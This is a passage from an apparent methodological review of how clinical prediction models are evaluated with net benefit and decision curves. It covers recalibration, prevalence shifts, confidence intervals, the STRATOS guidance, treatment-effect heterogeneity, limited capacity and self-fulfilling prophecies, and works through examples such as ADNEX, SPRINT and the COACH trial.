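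Chi and Birbil give a formula that limits how far net benefit in new people can fall short of net benefit in the training data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of people and grows with the number of predictors and possible points. For the income data, which have 36 predictors, the limit is about 0.13, while the average net benefit in training was only about 0.10. For the heart disease data, with 303 patients and 32 predictors, the limit is above 1, which is higher than net benefit can ever be, so the formula gives no useful guarantee with only a few hundred patients. These limits describe the worst case, and the actual shortfall is usually much smaller. In the income data, the AUC was 0.881 in training and 0.880 in testing.

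Accurate probabilities are also useful because thresholds change. When the American statin threshold fell from 7.5% to 5% in 2026, a calibrated model needed no retraining for the new threshold, because doctors could compare the same predicted risks with 5% instead. A rule trained only at 7.5% would have had to be rebuilt. Thresholds also vary between patients, because some mind side effects more than others, and the same calibrated model can be used at each patient's threshold.

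A compromise is to fit the model with log loss and use net benefit or regret only to choose among a few versions of it, which might differ in the number of predictors or the complexity of the decision trees. The breast cancer model tuned to a threshold of 2% was built this way, and it had less regret than its rivals at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Because the developer compares a handful of versions instead of millions of possible scores, the winner is less likely to be best only by chance. The comparison still has to use people who were not in the training data. Averaging net benefit or regret over the plausible thresholds makes the choice depend less on the few people whose predicted risks are close to any one threshold.

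## Checking a finished model in new data

A decision curve describes the people whose data were used to calculate it, so a hospital that wants to use the model needs to know whether the curve holds for its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on people from the population it was developed in, from external validation, which tests it on people from another place, period or setting where doctors might use it. The curve can change in the new data because the predicted risks are wrong for these patients, or because the event is more or less common among them. It can also be inaccurate because the sample is small.

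### Wrong risks near the threshold

A decision curve that crosses one of the default strategies usually has a simple explanation. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit as

net benefit = share flagged × (event rate among the flagged − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, this is 0.647 × (0.716 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.443, as before. A matching formula gives the gain over intervening on everyone:

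gain = share not flagged × (threshold − event rate among the unflagged) ÷ (1 − threshold)

The predicted risks do not appear in either formula. They only determine who is flagged, so errors in them matter only when they put people on the wrong side of the threshold. The table shows the net benefit of the two-risk model, whose accurate risks are 26.7% and 2.9%, after two kinds of distortion.

| Threshold | Accurate risks | Risks doubled | Risks divided by four | Treat everyone |
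|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.014 | 0 | −0.286 |

Doubling the predicted risks does no harm at a threshold of 7% or 20%, because the model still flags the same 300 people. It does harm at a threshold of 30%, because a group with an event rate of 26.7% now has a predicted risk of 53%, and treating that group is worse than treating no one. Dividing the risks by four lowers the highest one to 6.7%, so a doctor with a threshold of 7% treats nobody. Because 10% of these people have the event, the doctor would do better to ignore the model and treat everyone.

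Overestimated risks tend to show up at thresholds above the prevalence, where the net benefit curve drops below zero. Underestimated risks tend to show up at thresholds below the prevalence, where the curve falls under the line for treating everyone. Hoessly's example of underestimation is a model for seriously ill hospital patients that uses only age and blood pressure. Between thresholds of about 10% and 23%, it does no better than treating everyone, because the patients it leaves untreated have an event rate above the threshold. Chance can produce the same crossings in a small sample, so they are a reason to check calibration, not proof that it is poor.

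Hoessly suggests plotting the positive predictive value at each threshold next to the decision curve, to show where it is higher than the threshold. This plot is most useful at high thresholds, where few people are flagged and every decision curve shrinks towards zero. But it cannot rank two models that flag different numbers of people. In the earlier comparison, test B had a positive predictive value of 53% and test A only 14%, yet A was the better test at a threshold of 5%.

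Flores and colleagues point out that only the threshold matters for a given decision, so a model can be badly calibrated elsewhere and still support that decision. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in some cohorts lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the difference between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. Researchers can therefore correctly pick the better of two models and still be wrong about whether either is worth using.

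### Recalibrating ADNEX

Most calibration checks start with the ratio of observed to expected events. ADNEX predicted about 353 cancers in the 894 new patients and there were 434, a ratio of 1.23. The calibration slope shows whether the risks are too spread out (below 1) or too close together (above 1), and ADNEX's was 0.93, which is about right. ADNEX ranked these women well, but the calibration plot of observed event rates against predicted risks was above the diagonal almost everywhere, which means the predicted risks were too low for nearly all of them.

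Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot the most informative of these checks, because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others and still have a ratio of 1. They advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which often misses serious miscalibration in small studies and can be significant in very large ones even when the miscalibration is trivial.

They then recalibrated ADNEX by fitting a logistic regression with the log-odds of its predicted risk as the only predictor. This shifts and stretches the predicted risks but keeps the women in the same order of risk.

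| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Youden index at 10% | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| F1 score at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, the Youden index and the F1 score (an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value) got much worse. Someone who judged ADNEX by those three measures would have rejected the better version.

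Based on the published sensitivities and specificities, recalibration moved 118 women from below the 10% threshold to above it, and 13 of them had cancer. ADNEX then found 427 of the 434 cancers instead of 414, but it also led to 105 more unneeded advanced operations. Measured by accuracy, that is 92 more mistakes. But a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unneeded operations to find one more cancer, so finding 13 more justifies up to 117, and the change is a small improvement. Net benefit barely moved because the cancer rate among the 118 women was 11%, only just above the threshold.

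### When ordinary recalibration is not enough

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, proved that, among versions of a model that rank people in the same order, the one calibrated at the threshold has the highest net benefit. An analyst can therefore measure the net benefit lost to miscalibration by keeping the exchange rate fixed and comparing net benefit at the best possible cutoff with net benefit at the actual threshold. This is similar to the extra line that Millard and colleagues suggest for decision curves. For the two-risk model with its risks divided by four, a cutoff of 7% gives a net benefit of zero and any cutoff between 0.7% and 6.7% gives 0.063, so the loss is 0.063.

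Ordinary recalibration fits all levels of risk at once, so its estimates can be wrong at the threshold even when they are right on average. Mishra and colleagues simulated a model that underestimated risks near a 30% threshold and overestimated them elsewhere. Ordinary recalibration in 5,000 people raised the model's standardised net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455, while two methods that concentrate on the threshold raised it to about 0.50. With only 500 people, most of that advantage disappeared.

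They also tested the methods on the American heart risk calculator and its old statin threshold of 7.5%, in 538 Black men from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis. The calculator predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had an event. Ordinary recalibration cut the false positive rate from 65% to 35%, but it also cut sensitivity from 87% to 55%, so the standardised net benefit hardly changed (0.175 before and 0.165 after). A method that gives more weight to men with risks near the threshold raised it to 0.295. Because there were fewer than 40 events, the 95% interval was wide (0.01 to 0.58), so this is only weak evidence that the method helps.

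Mishra and colleagues warn against recalibrating a model automatically. It may be poorly calibrated in new data because a laboratory measures a predictor differently, in which case it is better to fix the measurement than to adjust the predicted risks.

Calibration is also harder to interpret once doctors are using the model. If the model predicts a poor outcome and doctors withhold treatment as a result, the prediction may cause the poor outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and warn that a model can stay calibrated after deployment and still make patients worse off.

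### A different prevalence

A model can also fail in a new place because the event is rarer there. Suppose a clinic uses the two-risk model, but 3% of its patients have the event instead of 10%. If the predicted risks are distributed as before among people with the event and among people without it, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC are unchanged. Per 1,000 patients, it flags 24 with the event and 237 without it. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit drops from 0.056 to −0.002, so treating no one would be better.

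In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues give a correction for this situation that needs no new patients, only the new prevalence:

- In the old data, weight each event by new prevalence ÷ old prevalence, and each nonevent by (1 − new prevalence) ÷ (1 − old prevalence).
- Multiply the odds of every predicted risk by the odds of the new prevalence ÷ the odds of the old one.

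In the example, multiplying the odds by 0.28 changes the two risks to 9.2% and 0.8%. Both are below the threshold, so nobody would be treated based on the adjusted model, which is the correct decision. If the evaluator had reweighted the patients without adjusting the risks, the model would have seemed harmful when it only needed correcting.

Developers sometimes cause this problem. When an event is rare, they may oversample by adding copies of the events to the training data, and the model then learns a prevalence that is too high. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for large coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After oversampling, it predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all the log-odds by one constant brought the ratio of observed to expected events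 from 0.054 to 1.00 and the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The 95% interval for the new ratio was wide, from 0.5 to 2, and the highest predicted risks were still too high.

The correction assumes that people with the event are alike in every population and only their number changes. This is plausible when a disease causes the symptoms the model uses, but less plausible for heart attacks, which are rarer in some populations because people there are younger or smoke less. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*, by McGeechan and colleagues, studies this second situation. They simulated populations with mean ten-year risks from almost 0% to almost 100%, kept the treatment cutoff at 20%, and added the same moderately strong predictor to the same model in each.

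The gain in AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 throughout. As in their simulations with a strong model, the gain in net benefit was largest where the mean risk was close to the cutoff, and it shrank towards zero as the mean risk moved away from the cutoff in either direction. A marker will therefore look more useful in a population with a mean risk of 20% than in one with a mean risk of 5%.

McGeechan and colleagues then added systolic blood pressure to a model of cardiovascular disease in the Framingham data, again with a 20% cutoff.

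| | Men (3,969) | Women (4,522) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ten-year risk | 15.6% | 8.2% |
| Rise in event rate per 20 mmHg | 30% | 48% |
| Gain in AUC | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 without blood pressure | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 with blood pressure | 47.5 | 12.1 |
| Gain per 1,000 (95% interval) | 3.5 (−1.6 to 7.7) | 3.3 (−1.3 to 6.4) |

Blood pressure is a stronger predictor in women than in men, and adding it increases the AUC more than twice as much in women. The gain in net benefit is about the same for both sexes, probably because fewer women have risks near 20%. Neither gain can be assumed to hold in a clinic with older or younger patients. McGeechan and colleagues recommend weighting the results to match the population that will use the model. The Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration similarly weighted measures of reclassification by applying results for each age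 and sex to the standard European population. Such weighting works only if the study has enough people in every age and sex group.

### Does a gain have to be statistically significant?

In the kidney artery data, adding creatinine raised net benefit by 0.022, but the 95% interval included zero. Under decision theory, the better option is still to use creatinine, as long as the test costs next to nothing, because that has the higher expected benefit. Many researchers would leave creatinine out because the gain is unproven, but doctors have to see the next patient with or without a creatinine result and can't postpone that choice until the evidence is significant.

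A rule that requires significance favours whatever doctors already do. If they were already using creatinine, the same interval would fail to show that dropping it is safe. The rule also requires very large studies. Given ADNEX's results at a 10% threshold, a study would need about 1,000 women for an 80% chance of finding a significant gain over advanced surgery for all. If the gain were a tenth as large but varied just as much from woman to woman, the study would need about 100,000.

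Separate intervals for two strategies can also mislead by hiding a difference between them. The net benefit of ADNEX has a 95% interval of 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 of advanced surgery for all. But a sample that happens to include more cancers raises the net benefit of both strategies. The interval for the difference between them, calculated from the counts, runs from about 0.004 to 0.025 and excludes zero. Strategies should be compared using the interval around their difference, regardless of whether their curves' bands overlap.

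Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for every kind of measure except those of clinical utility, noting that intervals and P values for utility contradict the principles of decision analysis. They still print utility intervals for ADNEX to illustrate the measures. Hoessly recommends confidence bands on decision curves because observed net benefit varies from sample to sample, so a model may by chance appear better than a default strategy when it is worse, or the reverse.

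A policy maker who has to buy software and train staff can reasonably want to know how likely the model is to do harm, and can include those costs in the comparison. But when the estimate favours the model, the uncertainty shown by the confidence interval does not make the default strategy better in expectation. This reasoning assumes that the estimate is unbiased. If researchers tried ten models and reported the one with the highest net benefit in the same data, its expected net benefit is lower than the reported figure.

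Uncertainty is more directly useful for deciding whether to collect more data. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better decisions would be if the true net benefit were known. If the true gain from creatinine follows a normal curve around the estimate, there is about a 6.5% chance that creatinine makes decisions worse. Knowing the truth would let doctors drop it if so. Averaged over all possible values of the true gain, this would add about 4 true positives per 10,000 patients. For ADNEX against advanced surgery for all, the same calculation gives less than a tenth of a true positive per 10,000. Another study like the first would be worth considering for creatinine if many patients face the decision, but nearly pointless for ADNEX at this threshold.

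The calculation covers only sampling error, not the possibility that ADNEX performs differently in another hospital, which may be a better reason for a new study. Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed more complete methods for validation studies in two papers (2023 and 2025) cited in *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026). At present, the simplest useful addition to a decision curve is the probability that the model is the best strategy at each threshold.

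### The STRATOS recommendations

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their review for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods for observational studies. They sorted 32 measures into five domains and applied two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe predictions in purely statistical terms or evaluate decisions in a way that properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes.

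| Domain | Measures | Meeting both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance | 9 | 7 |
| Classification | 11 | 0 |
| Clinical utility | 3 | 3 |

Of the 15 measures that fail, 12 are improper, two (the partial AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve) mix statistical and decision-related aims, and the F1 score does both. The classification measures all fail because a threshold implies a weight for each kind of mistake, and these measures use other weights or none.

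Meeting the criteria is not enough for a place in a paper. The guidance, which appeared in its journal version as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), names four essential items:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for people with the event and people without it

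The last item shows how many people have risks close to the threshold, and so how many decisions a small calibration error would change. Sensitivity and specificity may be added as description if both are given. The Brier score and log loss are optional, because separate results for discrimination and calibration show more about what is wrong with a model. However, Van Calster and colleagues find the two scores useful for choosing between models.

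### What researchers report

Common practice is very different. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the evaluation measures in those with a yes-or-no classifier. Accuracy was the most common measure at the general machine learning conference ICML (55.8% of these papers) and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability (61.3%). At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% of these papers reported the AUC, 33.6% reported accuracy, and 27.7% reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

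A second reading by a stronger model gave results consistent with these, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The figures for accuracy and the AUC are probably reliable. The survey is less informative about rarer measures, because the list of measures that the first model could choose from for its summary left out the Brier score and net benefit.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, found that authors rely mainly on the AUC and seldom report decision curves.

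### A checklist for a published evaluation

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide a formal tool for assessing the quality and risk of bias of prediction-model studies. For a quick reading, these questions catch most of the problems:

- Does the paper name the decision, and do its thresholds come from benefits and harms?
- Did the researchers test the model on people whose data they had not used to build it, in a setting like the one where doctors would use it?
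- Does the calibration plot stay close to the diagonal around the thresholds that matter?
- Is the prevalence similar to that in the reader's own patients? If not, did the researchers adjust both the weights and the risks?
- Does the model beat treating everyone, treating no one and any model already in use, in the same people and at every plausible threshold?
- Were there enough events? Early advice was at least 100 to 200, and newer formulas give a figure for each study.
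- If the paper gives an interval, is it for the difference between strategies?
- Would the conclusion survive if the AUC, accuracy and any reclassification index were deleted?

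## What net benefit leaves out

A model can have a higher net benefit than both default strategies in new patients, at every reasonable threshold, and still not improve anyone's health. Net benefit uses predictions and outcomes to estimate what would happen if people acted on the model, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the treatment, the clinic and the patients. Some of these assumptions are usually safe, but others can make a harmful model look useful.

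### When the treatment works better for some people

Net benefit counts every true positive as 1, however much the treatment helps that person. This is reasonable if a pill prevents the same share of heart attacks in everyone who takes it, but not if it works best in people at lower risk. In the following invented population, a heart attack again does 100 units of harm and the pill does 2.

| | Older people | Younger people |
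|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 |
| Risk of a heart attack without the pill | 20% | 8% |
| Share of heart attacks the pill prevents | 5% | 50% |
| Average harm prevented per person | 1 | 4 |
| Average gain after the pill's own harm | −1 | +2 |

Overall, the pill prevents 25 of 140 heart attacks, or 17.9%, so the threshold appears to be 0.02/0.179, or 11.2%. A model that predicts both groups' risks perfectly flags only the older group, which gives it a net benefit of 0.050, compared with 0.032 for treating everyone and zero for treating no one. But treating the older group does 500 units of harm, while treating everyone does 500 units of good. Treating only the younger group, which the model doesn't flag, does 1,000 units of good.

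Something similar may happen with blood pressure. In SPRINT, a large randomised trial, intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 25%, and the original analysis found no significant differences in the effect between demographic groups. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis with a causal forest, a machine learning method that predicts the effect of a treatment instead of the risk of an event. Treating people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more lowered their risk by 1.65 percentage points on average, compared with 9.36 points for treating those whom the forest expected to benefit. However, choosing people by their estimated benefit tends to select those whose benefit was overestimated by chance, so a gap this large needs confirming in another trial.

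Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, predict a person's benefit from their risk without treatment and a treatment effect that can vary between people. A simpler approach, called risk modelling, keeps the relative effect the same for everyone. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, apply it to a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 patients with heart attacks. Mortality was 7.3% with the older drug and 6.3% with the newer one, a relative reduction of about 14%. If that reduction applies to everyone, the newer drug lowers a 2% risk of death by 0.3 percentage points and a 20% risk by 2.7.

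The alternative, effect modelling, lets the relative effect differ between patients. It could detect the problem that risk modelling would miss in the invented example, but it needs far more data because a difference between two effects is much harder to estimate than a single effect.

### Checking predicted benefits against a trial

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a predicted benefit is hard to check. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) solved this with data from trials. The method replaces the threshold probability with T, the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment. T equals the harm of the treatment divided by the harm of the event, so a patient with a T of 5% considers the event 20 times as bad as the treatment.

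The model predicts each trial participant's risk with and without treatment, and recommends treatment if the difference is greater than T. The analyst keeps only the participants whom the trial happened to assign to the option the model recommends. Because the assignment was random, their outcomes show what would happen if everyone followed the model. Then

net benefit = drop in event rate − share of patients treated × T

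Vickers and colleagues tried this on pooled trials of chemotherapy after surgery for bowel cancer, where the event was recurrence or death within five years. The results at a T of 5% were as follows.

| Strategy | Patients | Events | Share treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy for no one | 1,397 | 568 (40.7%) | 0% | 0 |
| Chemotherapy for everyone | 1,474 | 472 (32.0%) | 100% | 0.036 |
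| Follow the model | 1,453 | 482 (33.2%) | 61% | 0.044 |

Following the model spares 39% of patients chemotherapy but slightly raises the event rate. Dividing the gain of 0.008 by T gives the equivalent of 16 fewer courses of chemotherapy per 100 patients with no extra events.

The model helped patients with a T between about 4% and 10%. At 2% or 3%, following it was worse than treating everyone, by the equivalent of one more recurrence or death for every 143 patients. This matters because, in a survey of breast cancer patients, half said they would accept chemotherapy for a reduction of less than 5 points. The gains are also probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers built and tested the model on the same trials. When Vickers and colleagues built another model from one of the trials, its gain at a T of 10% looked about twice as large (0.028 against 0.013).

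The simple version of the method suits trials with arms of about equal size. If twice as many patients received the treatment as the control, the retained group would contain too many treated patients, and the analyst would have to reweight it.

Later researchers have adapted the usual measures of prediction to treatment benefit. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* distinguishes discrimination for benefit, which is how well a model ranks patients by how much they gain, from calibration for benefit, which is how closely predicted benefits match observed ones. For example, if a model is calibrated for benefit, the event rates in the two arms differ by about 5 percentage points among patients with a predicted benefit of about 5 points. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* deals with time-to-event outcomes.

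### Too few places

Net benefit treats each decision separately, but a clinic with a fixed number of places has to rank people, as with the intensive-care beds. The cutoff is then the predicted risk of the last person to get a place.

*Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (Katki, 2017) examined who should have a genetic test for BRCA1/2 mutations, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. British and US guidelines then offered the test to women whose risk of carrying a mutation was above 10%. Others wanted to test all women, at $500 to $1,000 each, although 99.75% would test negative. The mutations are about ten times as common among Ashkenazi Jews, and 102 of the 4,589 Ashkenazi volunteers in Katki's data had one. The table shows results per 1,000 people, calculated from Katki's figures.

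| Cutoff | People tested | Carriers found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | about 6 |
| 0.78% | 440 | about 18 |
| None | 1,000 | about 22 |

A clinic with room for 45 people in every 1,000 is in effect using a 10% cutoff, and one with room for 440 is using 0.78%. Capacity sets these cutoffs, not a weighing of benefits and harms. The 560 people the second clinic leaves out include about four carriers, a rate of 0.8%. That is roughly the cutoff, so someone whose own threshold was 0.78% would gain almost nothing from the model compared with testing everyone, and the clinic stops at 440 because it is short of appointments.

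If the clinic can't test everyone, a better baseline is to test as many people as the model selects, but choose them at random. Katki calls the gain over this baseline the net benefit of information. Testing 440 people at random would find about 10 carriers, so the model adds about 8. To compare two models, *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, by Rapsomaniki and colleagues, sets a separate cutoff for each so that the same number of people are treated under both.

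Ranking by risk can also give the places to people who would benefit little. Many American health plans offer extra support to patients likely to need emergency care. A patient on a ventilator has a very high predicted risk but would gain little from help with appointments, while a person who has just started insulin may have a lower risk and gain much more. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 patients in Washington State with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. All were in the top 30% by risk, which was as many as the programme could contact. Some clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, while others switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the trend in the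 other clinics.

The clinics and the company running the programme chose who would switch, rather than assigning them at random, and some of the researchers work for that company. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Staff engaged only 31% of the patients, and the estimated effect among them, 208 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, would account for about 64 of the 92 fewer visits overall. Patients who never used the service should not have improved because of it, so other differences between the clinics may explain part of the result.

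### Events spread over years

A ten-year net benefit counts a heart attack next month the same as one nine years from now. Calculating it also requires knowing who had an event within ten years, but some participants leave the study early and others die of something else. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) handles this by estimating the share of true positives as the share of people flagged times the estimated proportion of those people who have the event by the chosen year. That proportion comes from the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which accounts for the fact that a person who has died of cancer can no longer have a heart attack. Treating people who die of other causes as if they had left the study would overstate the number of true positives, especially among the old.

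Rapsomaniki and colleagues go further and measure net benefit in event-free life years, the years people live before a first heart attack or stroke:

net benefit = share treated × (event-free years gained per treated person − k × years of treatment per treated person)

Here k is the burden of a year of treatment as a fraction of the value of an event-free year. The analyst can work it out from the risk threshold, because the benefit and burden of treatment should be equal for a person exactly at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 20% risk over ten years, as it was in Britain at the time, and statins cut the rate of events by a fifth. If events occur at a constant rate, a person at the threshold gains 0.195 event-free years, or about 71 days, from 9.2 years of treatment. So k is 0.195/9.2, or 0.021, which means that the burden of taking statins for a year is equal to losing about 8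 event-free days.

At £20,000 per event-free year, the figure McGeechan and colleagues used, that is about £430 a year. This is a lot for a drug that Rapsomaniki and colleagues describe as relatively cheap, even allowing for side effects. Britain has since lowered the threshold to 10%, which implies a little over £200 a year.

Measuring benefit in event-free years need not change which model looks better. In McGeechan and colleagues' simulations, gains in net benefit and in event-free years moved together until the mean risk reached the cutoff, then diverged above it. The main advantage of life years is that they can be compared with other health gains and with money, but estimating them requires strong assumptions. Rapsomaniki and colleagues assume that everybody takes the pills for the full ten years, that nobody has their risk reassessed, and that the treatment has the same relative effect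 in everyone, and they leave out the cost of screening.

### Counting money and quality of life

Deciding whether to pay for a model, a test and the treatments that follow requires a full cost-effectiveness analysis. Such an analysis usually measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good the person's health is.

Net benefit does not measure how much health a model adds. For example, the coronary calcium score raised net benefit by 0.0039 at a 10% threshold. Suppose a coronary event loses a person 4 QALYs and treatment prevents a quarter of events. The benefit and harm of treatment then add up to 1 QALY, which a 10% threshold splits into a benefit of 0.9 and a harm of 0.1. The score therefore gains 0.0039 × 0.9, or 0.0035 QALYs per person scanned, which is worth about £70 to a health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY. If an event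 lost a person only 1 QALY, the scan would be worth about £17, with the same threshold and net benefit.

An economist would also subtract the price of drugs for the 196 extra people the score flags, add the savings from avoided hospital stays, and follow patients for longer than five years. A health service planning to scan millions of people needs this fuller analysis, but a doctor who already has the predictors and a free calculator can do without it.

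### Different values behind the same threshold

The threshold gives the ratio of harm to benefit but not the size of either. *The continuous net benefit* illustrates this with two groups of patients. The first group has a threshold of 10%, and neither a diagnosis nor a false alarm matters much to them. The second has a threshold of 11%, and for them the decision is a matter of life and death. An unweighted average of the net benefits at 10% and 11% gives both groups the same weight.

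Choosing a model by its average net benefit across groups can favor the wrong one. Suppose a true positive is worth 0.01 QALYs in the first group and 2 in the second, and the groups are equally large. Model X raises net benefit by 0.010 in the first group only, and model Y raises it by 0.008 in the second group only. X has the higher average gain (0.005 against 0.004), but Y produces 160 times as many QALYs. Two people with the same 10% threshold can also differ in how much they gain from a true positive. Averaging net benefit doesn't reveal this difference, because a decision curve depends only on H/B, which is the same for both people, and not on how large H and B are.

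The remedy is to weight the net benefit at each threshold by how much the treatment helps. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as much disease as statins, its net benefit gets half the weight. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, who developed this approach, tested it on two models of heart disease in the Framingham data. They let the threshold for statins vary between patients, and assumed that the harm of treatment was constant while its benefit varied. The model with more predictors gained 0.7 true positives per 100 people over the simpler one, the same gain as when they gave everyone a 10% threshold. The more detailed analysis made no difference here, probably because one model was better throughout the range.

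Decision curves also assume that people with a particular threshold are otherwise like everybody else in the data. The net benefit of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX at a 5% threshold comes from all 894 women. But women who would choose advanced surgery at a 5% risk may be younger or healthier than the rest, and the model may work better or worse for them. If these women can be identified, they need their own decision curve.

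### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The data behind a decision curve usually come from patients whose doctors did not use the model, and the calculation assumes that future doctors would always follow it. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX's net benefit is 0.0144 higher than that of advanced surgery for everyone. If surgeons ignored the model for a random half of the women and gave that half advanced surgery, the gain would halve. Real surgeons would not ignore it at random, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller than this.

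Past treatment also distorts the records. If a statin prevented a patient's heart attack, the patient is recorded as having no event, and a model's correct prediction of high risk counts as a false positive. Rapsomaniki and colleagues therefore excluded people who were already taking statins, where the studies recorded statin use.

The consequences can be much worse when doctors reserve a treatment for the people with the best prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only those a model expects to survive six months. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond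 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most. The numbers below are invented to fit this story.

| Patients alive at six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| After the model (only slow-growing tumours treated) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Using the model causes 20 more deaths, even though it was perfectly calibrated in the hospital's records. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because patients with fast-growing tumours, now untreated, do even worse than the others. A decision curve would not have shown this harm in advance. With six-month survival as the event and a threshold of 50%, the model's net benefit in the old records is (60 − 40)/200 = 0.10, compared with zero for treating everybody. The calculation assumes that the patients who survive are the ones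 treatment helps.

A hospital that monitors only the accuracy of predictions might make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is preventing heart attacks. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for one group and a 5% risk for another of equal size, and doctors who previously treated nobody start giving statins to the first group. If the statins cut that group's risk to 15%, the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.64 and the model seems to overestimate risk.

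Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either no group's treatment changed or treatment changed only where it has no effect. Perfect calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model has made no difference to outcomes. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, but more generally, predictive performance alone cannot distinguish a harmful model from a useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

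Developers can avoid part of the problem by predicting each patient's outcome under each treatment option. With such predictions, the hospital would have seen that radiotherapy doubled survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. Making these predictions requires trial data, or observational data with good information on why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Trials of the model itself

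The most direct way to test whether a model improves patients' health is to give it to some doctors and not others, then compare their patients' health. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other caregivers rather than patients, because a doctor who has learned from the model might change how they treat all their patients. Where a trial is impossible, *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) recommends imitating one with observational data that the developers did not use to build the model.

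Such trials have to be large, because a model changes the treatment of only some patients. Suppose it changes treatment for one patient in ten and lowers those patients' event rate by 4 percentage points. If the overall event rate was 10%, it falls to 9.6%, and a trial needs roughly 90,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few models will get a trial that large, so net benefit is useful for choosing which ones to test. Often researchers have not even calculated it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, found that decision curves were still the exception and that most published machine learning models had no evidence that they would improve decisions.

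A trial is more feasible when the tool affects most patients' care, as in the COACH trial. Lee, Straus and colleagues (2022), in *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes*, studied 5,452 patients who came to ten Ontario hospitals with acute heart failure. All the hospitals began with usual care and switched to the new approach at different, randomly assigned times. After the switch, staff used a score to estimate each patient's risk of death, admitted high-risk patients, and sent low-risk patients home within three days with standardised outpatient care.

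Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients in the intervention phase had died or been hospitalized for a cardiovascular problem, compared with 14.5% in the usual-care phase. The adjusted hazard was 12% lower in the intervention phase, with a 95% interval from 1% to 22% lower. The trial tested the score and the outpatient care together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and a hospital that adopted only the score might not get the same result.
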